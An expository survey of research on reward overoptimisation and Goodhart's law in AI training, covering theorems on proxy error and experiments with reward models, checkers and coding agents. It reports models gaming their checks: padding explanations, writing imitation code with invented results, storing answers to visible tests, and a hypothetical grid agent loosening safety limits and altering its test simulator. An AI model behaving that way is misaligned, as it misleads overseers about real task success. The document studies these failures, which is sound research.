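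Kwa and colleagues show that this hope is justified if goal and error are independent and light-tailed, and the goal has no upper bound. The best policy's expected goal then grows without limit as the penalty weight β shrinks to zero, so loosening the penalty improves the goal as well as the reward.

When the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average reward a lot with very little KL penalty. Suppose that under the base model the chance of a reward above x is 1/x³. A new policy behaves like the base model 99% of the time and gives answers with rewards above 1,000 the other 1%. Its average reward rises by about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. If it instead gives answers with rewards above 100,000 one time in 10,000, the average reward rises by the same amount and the KL divergence falls to about 0.002 nats. If the base model's rewards followed a bell curve with a standard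 deviation of 1, raising the average by 15 would require a KL divergence of at least about 112 nats.

By continuing in this way, a policy can reach any average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. It gives the same answers as the base model nearly all the time, so if the goal is light-tailed, its expected value ends up no higher than the base model's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", which is a rather strong name, since the outcome is no worse than the base model's. This part of their argument does not require the error to be independent of the goal.

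The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under a fixed penalty, reward and KL divergence would more likely grow together, and performance on the goal might also improve. They expect little or no such improvement from training that holds KL divergence at a fixed value. A bounded reward would prevent the catastrophe, but it could also misstate the goal. For example, if a trading program's reward stops changing beyond a certain profit or loss, the program has no incentive to make larger profits or avoid larger losses.

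### What researchers have measured

Which of these theorems applies to language models depends on the errors of real reward models. Kwa and colleagues examined two, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores for random strings and Starling's scores for the written texts looked roughly like bell curves. The shape of Starling's scores for random strings was ambiguous.

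Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for strings that Starling would overrate. The best one they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. It was so improbable under the chat model that producing it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only roughly 0.02. This is evidence against the loophole, but they could not search every string, and they measured the tail of the reward rather than the error. A light-tailed reward suggests that the error is also light-tailed but does not prove it.

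Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They then deliberately made the tail heavy by raising the size of each reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign. This leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, so best-of-N would choose the same ones. But when they trained a small language model on the altered rewards with a KL penalty, its score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. So for this kind of training, the tail depends partly on the scale used for the reward model's scores.

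The tail can also change during training. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to find token sequences that a reward model would overrate. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a bell curve, and a separate reward model's scores eventually fell. The attack was artificial, since the target reward model received the answer's tokens without the prompt, but the result suggests that a tail that is light before training may not stay light.

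Measuring tails is difficult. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tested the methods on toxicity scores for text from four language models. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to make the tail much heavier, but with 30,000 prompts the effect was about thirty times smaller. All four models appeared to have very heavy tails when Zhou analysed the scores as probabilities between 0 and 1, but light tails after a standard transformation that removes those limits. Zhou also notes that Kwa and colleagues did not check whether their estimates were stable across different definitions of the tail.

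Researchers also use "heavy" to mean different things. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimated the tail separately for 500 prompts and found tails ranging from light to heavy with a single reward model. But their rewards run from 0 to 1, and they call a tail heavy when many answers score close to the maximum. Their result shows that prompts differ, but it isn't evidence of the rare, enormous errors that Kwa and colleagues worry about.

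Light-tailed, independent errors would not explain why Gao and colleagues' gold score eventually fell. Kwa and colleagues think dependence is the most likely explanation, since answers that a reward model overrates may tend to have features that people dislike. They also say that Gao and colleagues' reward models may have had heavier-tailed errors than the open ones.

Gui and colleagues checked more directly how good the top-scoring answers are. They tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers, using 32 answers to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of answers by score were correct at least as often as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in code generation. With the reward model InternLM2-7B, for example, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs instead of one at random lowered the share of correct programs by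 17 percentage points.

The spread of the scores' upper tail predicted poorly where limiting the number of candidates would help (0.36 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The share of top-scoring answers that were correct predicted this very well (0.98), but ordinary rank accuracy did almost as well (0.97). Neither measure can rule out a downturn beyond 32 candidates.

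## What follows when the proxy leaves part of the goal out

A test with no essay leaves out writing, however accurately it measures reading. This omission does not by itself make optimisation harmful. Suppose the goal is reading plus writing, and that across programmes both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated to each other. If a district tries 1,000 programmes and keeps the one with the best reading result, on average it gains about 3.2 in reading and writing stays the same, so the missing subject acts just like independent noise. Even if programmes that teach reading well tend to teach writing badly, with a correlation of −0.5, writing falls by about 1.6 and the district still gains about 1.6 overall.

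In *Constructing Goodhart* (2019), Wentworth looked for a simple model in which optimising a proxy close to the goal gives worse results than not optimising at all, and found that noise alone would usually not produce one.

Wentworth's answer uses the old story of Soviet nail factories that were given targets for the number of nails and met them by making huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The value of a factory's output depends on the number, size and strength of its nails. The number is a good proxy for deciding how many machines to run, because extra machines affect value only by producing more nails. But it is a bad proxy for choosing a mould, because a smaller mould increases the number of nails and also reduces their size.

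Even with moulds, the harm depends on the starting point. If the factory's mould is far too big, a smaller one improves both the number of nails and their size. But most factories have already made the improvements that have no downside. They are at a Pareto optimum, where nothing can be improved without making something else worse. From there, a factory can make more nails only by making their size or strength worse. That trade may be worthwhile at first, if the nails were better than they needed to be, but eventually the loss will outweigh the gain.

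### Two subjects and twenty hours

An example adapted from the philosopher Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) shows the pattern. A school has 20 hours a week to divide between reading and writing, and must by law spend at least one hour on each. Level 0 in a subject takes one hour a week, and each further level takes twice as many hours as the last, so h hours produce level log₂ h. The goal is the sum of the two levels, but the proxy is a test that measures reading perfectly and doesn't cover writing.

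| Hours of reading | Hours of writing | Reading level (proxy) | Writing level | Total (goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 1.00 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 6 | 14 | 2.58 | 3.81 | 6.39 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 14 | 6 | 3.81 | 2.58 | 6.39 |
| 18 | 2 | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 19 | 1 | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

A school that starts with too much writing benefits at first from pursuing the reading score but loses later, while one that starts with ten hours of each loses from the first hour it moves from writing to reading. The proxy contains no noise, so the remedy that Litowitz and colleagues recommend cannot help here. If the test were noisy, making it more reliable would only help the school find the 19-hour timetable sooner.

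The error here is the writing level with its sign reversed, so unlike independent noise, it grows as the school takes time from writing.

### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that this pattern is quite general. In their model, the world has several attributes, and people want more of each. Increasing any attribute uses more of a limited resource, and each attribute has a minimum value. A machine keeps changing the world to raise a proxy that includes only some of the attributes.

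The paper's first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy has fallen to its lowest value. If writing were still above its minimum, the machine could raise its score by lowering writing slightly and using the freed resources for reading, so it would not yet have settled.

This may not be a disaster, since the lowest value might be tolerable. Their second theorem says when the loss can be as large as anyone cares to name. It needs two conditions:

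1. Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of the goal, the set of affordable states at or above that level is compact.)
2. At least one of the missing attributes can fall low enough.

The result then holds for every proxy that omits something, whatever method the machine uses to optimise it. Diminishing returns are the main reason to expect the first condition to hold. It does, for example, if resource use and benefits add up across attributes, each extra unit of an attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and the benefit per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

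The school example shows how this happens if the legal minimum is removed and pupils can forget what they already know. With 36 seconds of writing a week, reading reaches 4.32 and writing drops to −6.64, for a total of −2.32. Each further halving of the writing time lowers writing by a whole level and raises reading very slightly, so a machine that maximises only the reading score will keep cutting the writing time.

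Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but include only the first two in the proxy. The squares of the four attributes cannot add up to more than 100. In their simulation, total value rose, levelled off and then fell below its starting point. The same happened when the proxy contained any other pair of attributes.

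Neth argues that the first condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee harm. The school example meets the condition, but a school that starts with only four hours of each subject ends slightly better off, with its total rising from 4 to 4.25, because of the lower limit on writing. The condition is too strong because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, and pursuing reading alone would spoil a balanced timetable even with such a limit.

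He proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that in every best possible state, at least one of the missing attributes is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then can't lead to a best state. Actual Balance requires that some missing attribute is now above its minimum, and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy must then leave things worse than they are now. The school with four hours of each subject doesn't satisfy Actual Balance, but a school that starts at level 3 in both does, because its total is 6 and no timetable with writing at its minimum gets above 4.25.

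Actual Balance is also easier to check, because it only requires knowing which of two states is better. Neth defends it by arguing that the present state of the world is usually at least somewhat balanced, so reducing something important to nothing would make things worse, whatever else improved.

Neth also compares the loss with the resources needed to avoid it. Maximising the reading score leaves the school 2.40 below the best timetable. If measuring writing too would take less than 2.40 on the same scale, the school should do it. This would improve the proxy by covering more of the goal, not by reducing noise.

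These theorems describe where the process ends. When the decline begins depends on the route, about which the model assumes very little.

### Do the parts of a goal always compete?

The first theorem assumes that less writing always leaves more room for reading. In practice the two may help each other. Suppose each of the first three hours of writing practice raises the reading score more than another hour of reading would. A school that cares only about the reading score will then schedule three hours of writing. The model excludes this case. It also keeps costs fixed, which excludes inventions such as a textbook that improves both subjects at the same price.

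Even strict competition between attributes need not do harm. In another of Neth's examples, two attributes share five units of a resource, one for one, and the second is worth twice as much as the first. Optimising a proxy that counts only the second attribute puts all five units into it, which is the best choice even though the missing attribute falls to its minimum. The example works because returns do not diminish, so a mixture has no advantage.

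In *The reverse Goodhart problem*, Armstrong distinguishes two claims that people often confuse. One is that maximising a proxy raises the goal less than maximising the goal itself would, which is true almost by definition. The other is that maximising the proxy eventually lowers the goal, which is not true of every pair of proxy and goal.

Armstrong illustrates the difference with another nail factory, where the proxy is the number of straight pieces of metal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the factory makes 100 pieces, of which 90 are usable nails, and that heavy optimisation changes this to 1,000 pieces, of which 10 are usable nails. The factory now makes 80 fewer nails, but a stranger goal, equal to twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails, has risen from 110 to 1,990. The proxy overstates the first goal and understates the second by the same amount, the number of useless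 pieces, yet optimising it ruins the first and greatly advances the second.

The example seems artificial because hardly anyone has a goal like the second one. But it shows that whether optimisation does harm depends on what people want and what pursuing the proxy takes away from it, as well as on the size of the error.

### What it means for a proxy to be hackable

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) show that there is rarely a proxy whose score can never rise while the goal falls. They call a proxy and a goal hackable if one policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the goal.

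Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning just the attic then scores 1 and cleaning just the other two rooms scores 0, but the owner prefers the latter, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable even though it omits the kitchen, because no choice of rooms scores higher than one the owner prefers.

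This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot always cleans the attic and nothing else, while another always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic nine days out of ten. The first robot scores higher on the proxy, with 1 against an average of 0.9, even though it is worth only 1 to the owner and the second is worth an average of 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If all probabilistic policies are available, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the goal does and those that give every policy the same score. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so both proxy and goal are linear functions of those frequencies. If two such functions are not aligned, some small change will always raise one and lower the other.

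Considering only policies that score close to the maximum, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help, because both sets still leave room for small changes in every direction. But with a finite list of policies, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor a perfect copy of the goal's ranking.

A proxy counts as hackable if a bad step exists anywhere, however small the step is and whether or not training would take it, so the theorem doesn't show that every realistic proxy is dangerous. The robot that counts two rooms has a hackable proxy once it can act at random, but if it maximises that proxy it cleans at least two rooms out of three. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict. It also counts harmless cases, in which some policy would be very good for the goal but scores badly on the proxy. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is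 unlikely to come across a policy that solves climate change, so a proxy that would discourage that policy does no harm.

Evidence about actual harm has to come from other work, such as the experiments by Pan and colleagues that Skalse and colleagues cite. Pan and colleagues built proxies by hand for several simulated environments and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

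*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues that is closer to what a developer would want to know. It applies to proxies that correlate with the goal under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable only if its best policy does worse on the goal than the reference policy. If the reference robot cleans each room half the time, it averages 1.5 rooms. The best policy for the two-room proxy does better than that, so the proxy is not hackable in this sense.

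### How much a safe objective would have to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much information a designer must supply to make full optimisation safe. It studies objectives that reward outcomes regardless of how the agent achieves them, which it calls consequentialist. Such objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. Leaving the method open is also risky, because the agent may find one that nobody thought to forbid.

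In their model, the designer fixes a proxy in advance. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. To define a catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two baselines:

- The contemporary value is the best that a policy can achieve without any knowledge of the environment or the goal. An untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little damage.
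- The primordial value is the best that a fully informed agent can achieve while maximising a reward unrelated to the goal. A very capable robot that pursues an arbitrary aim might rearrange the world to suit it.

Marklund and colleagues consider cases where the second is far worse than the first. A catastrophe is a result below some threshold between the two.

They give the example of an agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so its code still passes. An agent acting at random would be very unlikely to do either.

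The theorem gives the minimum number of bits of information about the true reward that the proxy must contain if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

bits ≥ (1 / p) × D(threshold ‖ primordial value + half its standard deviation)

Here p is the highest attainability of any outcome, where attainability is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring the outcome about. D is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no events with the probabilities shown, and roughly measures how hard it is to pick out one safe outcome. The factor 1/p arises because the designer does not know which outcomes will be possible, so must in effect identify enough safe ones that at least one is likely to be possible.

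In the simplest version of the model, each outcome is either safe or unsafe. Suppose one in a thousand is safe, each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and the designer wants at least an even chance of a safe result. D is then about 4 bits, so the proxy must contain at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is less than many photographs. If each outcome has only a one-in-10¹⁵ chance of being attainable, the minimum is about 500 terabytes. The theorem does not establish which case is closer to reality.

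Marklund and colleagues think the requirement is prohibitive. They suggest that describing one outcome for the grid agent, including every future prompt and log, might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the formula depends on the number of bits needed to find some safe outcome, not the number needed to describe one in full. A terabyte would be necessary only if about one in 2 to the power of eight trillion outcomes were safe.

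The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning about one gives no information about the others. In practice, both people and reward models generalise. A second theorem therefore allows groups of outcomes with identical rewards, and replaces the attainability of single outcomes with that of groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that this need not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together or not at all. That is an extreme case. If instead a group contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the chance that at least one is attainable is 63%, and the factor 1/p falls from a million to about 1.6.

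Three other assumptions matter:

- What people value is statistically independent of what the environment makes possible. But people formed their values, and their examples of good outcomes, in the world the agent will act in.
- The designer never revises the proxy after the agent starts to learn, although Marklund and colleagues expect that revising it would make the task easier.
- The agent knows the environment and maximises the proxy fully. Marklund and colleagues note that current systems, which developers train for a limited time and then freeze, do not explicitly maximise anything once deployed.

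The theorem is therefore best read as a precise account of one way capability could make an incomplete objective disastrous. It is weaker evidence that any particular objective would be disastrous.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. The agent now chooses probabilities for its policies so as to maximise

λ × expected proxy reward − KL(new probabilities ‖ starting probabilities)

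where λ is the optimisation pressure. The starting probabilities are spread evenly over the policies that look best before anyone knows anything about the environment or the goal. The theorem says that however few bits the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some λ above zero for which the agent does better than the contemporary value. The only condition is that some of those initially equal policies might turn out to be better than others.

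This contradicts the strong reading of the futility thesis, since a small amount of pressure on a very crude proxy can help even in a model built to produce catastrophes. But the law guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists. It leaves open whether the designer's actual proxy is suitable, how large the gain is, and how to find the right λ, so practical ways of limiting pressure have to fill these gaps. The penalty also keeps the agent within its starting set of policies however large λ becomes. The agent therefore approaches the unrestricted maximiser of the catastrophe theorem only if all policies look equally good at the start, which Marklund and colleagues think is often true.

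### When the proxy is almost right

The omissions in these examples are large. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers proxies that match human values almost everywhere, or that include everything people care about. It calls a proxy catastrophic if enough optimisation, by any method, brings the expected value of the goal to its lowest possible level.

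In a world with finitely many states, none of them perfect, a single wrong value can make a proxy catastrophic. At a railway junction with two switches, people give the four settings values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last causes a crash. A proxy that matches the first three values but gives the crash a value of 1 is catastrophic. With 20 switches there are just over a million settings, so a proxy could match people's values for 99.9999% of them and still lead to a crash. If some states are perfect, a catastrophic proxy must also give the wrong value to every one of them.

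Cross and colleagues prove that, in a world that varies continuously, a catastrophic proxy exists however strict the test of its agreement with human values. They take a proxy that matches those values and add a very thin spike at the worst state. Random checks will almost never land on the spike, but a strong enough optimiser will find it.

Cross and colleagues acknowledge that a spike like this is contrived. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a small error that seems more likely in practice, in which the proxy gives a little credit for reaching a useful intermediate stage. Suppose reaching the real goal earns 100, but the agent must then wait about 1,000 steps before it can try again, so pursuing the goal earns about 0.1 per step. If the proxy also gives 5 for each step spent at the intermediate stage, the agent scores highest on the proxy by staying there forever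 and never reaching the goal.

In the last case, which is the closest to the school example, the proxy includes every attribute but may weight them differently than people do. Cross and colleagues show that some such proxy can bring the goal down to a given level exactly when at least one Pareto-optimal state is that bad. For the school, the worst Pareto-optimal timetable is 19 hours of one subject and one hour of the other, with a total of 4.25. So a proxy that includes writing can do as much damage as one that leaves it out.

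But the weights would have to be badly wrong. If the proxy is a weighted sum of the two levels, the school divides its hours in proportion to the weights. To produce the 19-hour timetable, the proxy must give reading at least 19 times the weight of writing. If it gives reading only twice the weight, the school spends 13.3 hours on reading and 6.7 on writing. Its total is then 6.47 instead of the best possible 6.64, a loss of under 3%, compared with 36% when the proxy leaves writing out.

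Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Estimating that probability would require a model of which proxies training tends to produce. They suggest starting with a preference for simple functions, but the probabilities would depend on the definition of simplicity. They expect that with a strict enough test, the most natural proxies would be well aligned with people's values.

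## Experiments that raise the pressure on reward models

Gao and colleagues tested how soon a real reward model becomes misleading, and how misleading it gets, which a proof that dangerous proxies exist does not show. They trained a small proxy on their gold reward model's choices, optimised answers against the proxy, and scored the results with both models.

These scores are easy to produce, so the experimenters could track both the proxy and the goal across tens of thousands of candidates. But the scores measure how far a small model differs from a large one, and people may disagree with both. In one example, a language model had to answer the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 drafts, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 30,000 drafts, the winner was a sentence about potholes that let in water and damage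 vehicles, and its gold score was 0.55, so the longer search had improved the answer by that measure.

The direction of this bias is unclear. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models tend to resemble one another. When the proxy and the gold model share a mistake, that mistake counts as success, so the experiment may understate the loss to people. But heavily optimised answers can be strange, and some of the measured loss may come from the gold model's errors in scoring them.

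### The curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion. To compare proxies of different sizes, they trained each on 90,000 comparisons. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold score then followed two simple formulas:

best-of-N: gain = d × (α − β × d)

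reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α governs the early rise and β the later decline. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the gold score under best-of-N peaks at a gain of 1 when d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 150 candidates. The gain is still 0.66 with 60,000 candidates and disappears at about 24 million. For any positive α and β, the gain disappears at four times the KL divergence of the peak under the best-of-N formula, and at about 7.4 times under the reinforcement-learning formula.

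Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates. They then tried 60,000, and the formula predicted the gold score well. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails near the start of training, where it implies that the gold score rises infinitely steeply.

Larger proxies did better. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every proxy size, while β shrank as the proxy grew, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline after the peak mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

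More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons left the gold score unchanged, while training once on 8,000 different ones raised it substantially.

A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher gold score, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is mild evidence against the idea that more capable models overoptimise sooner. However, the comparison covered only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues thought both models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

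The decline also occurs when developers train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's judgments instead of the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

### What more comparisons buy

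Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simple model and then tested it. In the model, the gold scores of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. If a developer has M comparisons and lets the policy move at most K nats from its starting point, the expected gain in gold score satisfies

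gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The formula combines two limits:

- A policy that moves K nats can raise the average of a bell-curve quantity by at most σ√(2K), whatever the developer knows.
- M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the developer knows nothing about the rest. The best possible choice is therefore the best relevant answer among those 2M, and the maximum of many bell-curve draws grows very slowly with their number.

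Aouad and colleagues also prove that, with well-chosen comparisons, a policy can achieve a gain of the same order. They conclude that the KL budget should be about ln(pM), because a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

The upper limit holds however the developer trains the proxy, so it is structural in a fairly strong sense. It limits the gain but does not imply a decline. The proof uses a proxy that scores each answer at its expected gold score given the comparisons, which is a form of shrinkage. With that proxy, raising the KL budget eventually stops helping but never lowers the expected gold score. Within this model, a decline like the one Gao and colleagues measured would therefore have to come from a proxy that uses its data less well.

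Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The prompts came from users of a public chatbot-comparison site, and about a third were about coding. For each of 1,000 prompts, a language model wrote 300 pairs of answers. Aouad and colleagues trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used each proxy to select among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold gain at any N.

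For the smallest proxy with accurate labels, a curve based on √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in this peak gain, compared with 80% for a curve based on √M and 57% for one based on M. The results were similar under tilting, an idealised form of reinforcement learning in which an answer's probability rises exponentially with its proxy score. For the larger proxies with accurate labels, the √(log M) curve accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation.

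A curve based on log M, without the square root, often fitted about as well. For the smallest proxy, it accounted for 99.0% of the variation with accurate labels and did slightly better than √(log M) with noisy ones. Statistical tests could not distinguish between the two curves for any run with that proxy, or for the 1.7-billion proxy with noisy labels and tilting. They favoured the square root for both larger proxies with accurate labels. Each fit used only ten values of M, so the experiment supports logarithmic growth more firmly than it supports the exact formula.

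To test the effect of noise, Aouad and colleagues drew each label at random, making the better answer more likely to win the larger its lead in gold score. This reversed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The peak gain still followed the √(log M) curve, which now accounted for 95% to 96% of the variation. According to the theory, random mistakes average out when an answer appears in many comparisons, so noise changes the size of the gain but not how it grows with M. Most of the reversed pairs were probably close calls, which makes the result less impressive than the share of reversed labels suggests. Still, it shows that noise in the labels need not produce equally damaging noise in the proxy.

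The attainable gain also grows slowly with more data. If p is ignored, the theory's leading term grows by a factor of √(ln 300,000 / ln 600), or about 1.40, so 500 times as many comparisons raise the gain by only 40%. The increase is larger if little of the data is relevant to each prompt. With p at 1%, the upper limit rises by 84%. Either way, collecting more comparisons, the obvious way to follow the advice of Litowitz and colleagues, is a slow remedy.

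There are several reasons for caution. In the model, a developer can gain nothing from answers that appeared in no comparison, but every test answer in the experiment was new, so the two agree only in the shape of the curve. Aouad and colleagues added comparisons by adding prompts, so quantity and variety increased together. They also used gold scores to find the best N, which an ordinary developer could not do. Finally, they reweighted fixed sets of answers instead of training a policy, which might have found answers outside those sets.

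### Rewards from automatic checks

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic check, such as comparing the answer with a known one or running unit tests (short programs that test whether code behaves as it should). This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Such checks are proxies too. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a check on the final answer does not test how the model reached it.

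Automatic checks also allow a cleaner experiment than a gold model does. Researchers can take an exact checker, add a known flaw, train a model against the flawed version and measure the true result with the original.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums of decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and found that random checker mistakes made training take longer but left accuracy similar. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports much the same for school mathematics problems. With 10% of verdicts reversed at random, two training runs achieved 91% and 106% of the improvement from an exact checker.

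Consistent mistakes were much worse, but only if they rewarded wrong answers. When the checker accepted any answer that was roughly right, accuracy improved for a while and then stopped, because nearly every answer earned full reward. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models added the word to mostly correct working, and accuracy again levelled off too low. When the word was "python", the models wrote imitation code with an invented result, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

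Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that answers beginning with "Certainly" were often correct anyway, while answers with imitation code were usually wrong. A mistake that rewards a common and harmful habit can therefore ruin the model. This is the harmful dependence between error and goal described in the theorems, and the checker's initial error rate does not measure it. In one comparison, the researchers made the checker accept wrong answers on only one side of the correct value, which halved the accepted range. The checker then made fewer mistakes at the start, but training ended with lower accuracy, perhaps because the models learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

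*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem in a task that is harder to check. The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters to explain the decisions of programs that allow or block requests based on ten features, such as the user's role. These programs have only 124,416 possible inputs, so the researchers could calculate exactly which features had decided each case. The true score rewards an explanation for citing those features and no others.

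The model improved from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 on new programs after 150 steps of training on the true score. Arunkumar and colleagues then switched to a proxy that gives full marks whenever the cited features are enough to determine the decision, even if the explanation also cites irrelevant ones. The proxy score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when only three mattered.

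Before any training, the damaged checker that allowed padding preferred the worse of two explanations 21% of the time. A cruder checker, which tested only whether the explanation stated the right decision, did so 50% of the time, no better than chance. Yet training with the cruder checker did less harm, with a final true score of 0.714. It gave almost every explanation full marks, so the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps.

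The size of the damage varied a lot between runs. In ten replications, the model trained on the padding-prone proxy always finished below the one trained on the true score, but by more than two standard errors in only seven. A developer with only the proxy would have noticed nothing wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves for its setting that even a complete record of training does not help detect wrongly accepted answers, so someone has to check a sample of answers independently.

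### Tests that developers really use

All these researchers planted the errors themselves. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied gaps that already existed in the tests for MBPP, a widely used set of simple programming problems with about three tests each. Zhang trained one group of models on the original tests and another on about 105 extra tests per problem. Each group consisted of five 400-step runs starting from a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

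The models trained on the original tests earned 8.4 percentage points more reward. But on new problems, scored with the extra tests, they finished only 0.2 points behind the others, and both groups had improved. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests stayed at around 15%. Zhang suggests that the weak tests rewarded mistakes the model already made but didn't teach it to make more. Performance on the goal therefore did not fall, despite the large gap between proxy and goal. Better measurement also made little difference, since replacing three tests with more than a hundred improved the result by at most about 0.75 points, the upper end of the margin of error. The results might differ with larger models or longer training.

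Coding agents put more pressure on tests because they can run the tests repeatedly and revise their work. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks. The agents could see tests of individual features but not the final tests, which combined those features. More rounds of search did not reliably close the gap between scores on the visible and final tests, and the largest gaps often grew.

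This gap is weaker evidence of harm than it looks. Combining features is difficult, so an agent can fail the hidden tests without having exploited the visible ones, and the gap can grow even while the hidden score improves. One case does show a clear loss. An agent wrote a genuine compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a computer, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Further search produced a table of stored answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search program kept the table because its visible score was higher.

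Whether more search does harm also depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models write programs until one passed the tests. Problems that needed many attempts tended to be hard, and programs that passed after many attempts were more often wrong. Further attempts could only help if wrong programs carried no penalty, but when they did carry one, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with free computing.

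Better tests sometimes work very well. In *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* (2025), adding tests consistently improved the programs chosen by best-of-N. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes puzzles in which a model must find a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". When the checker tested only whether each train was classified correctly, models listed the trains one by one instead of giving a rule. This shortcut disappeared when the checker also required the answer to work on an equivalent version of the puzzle.

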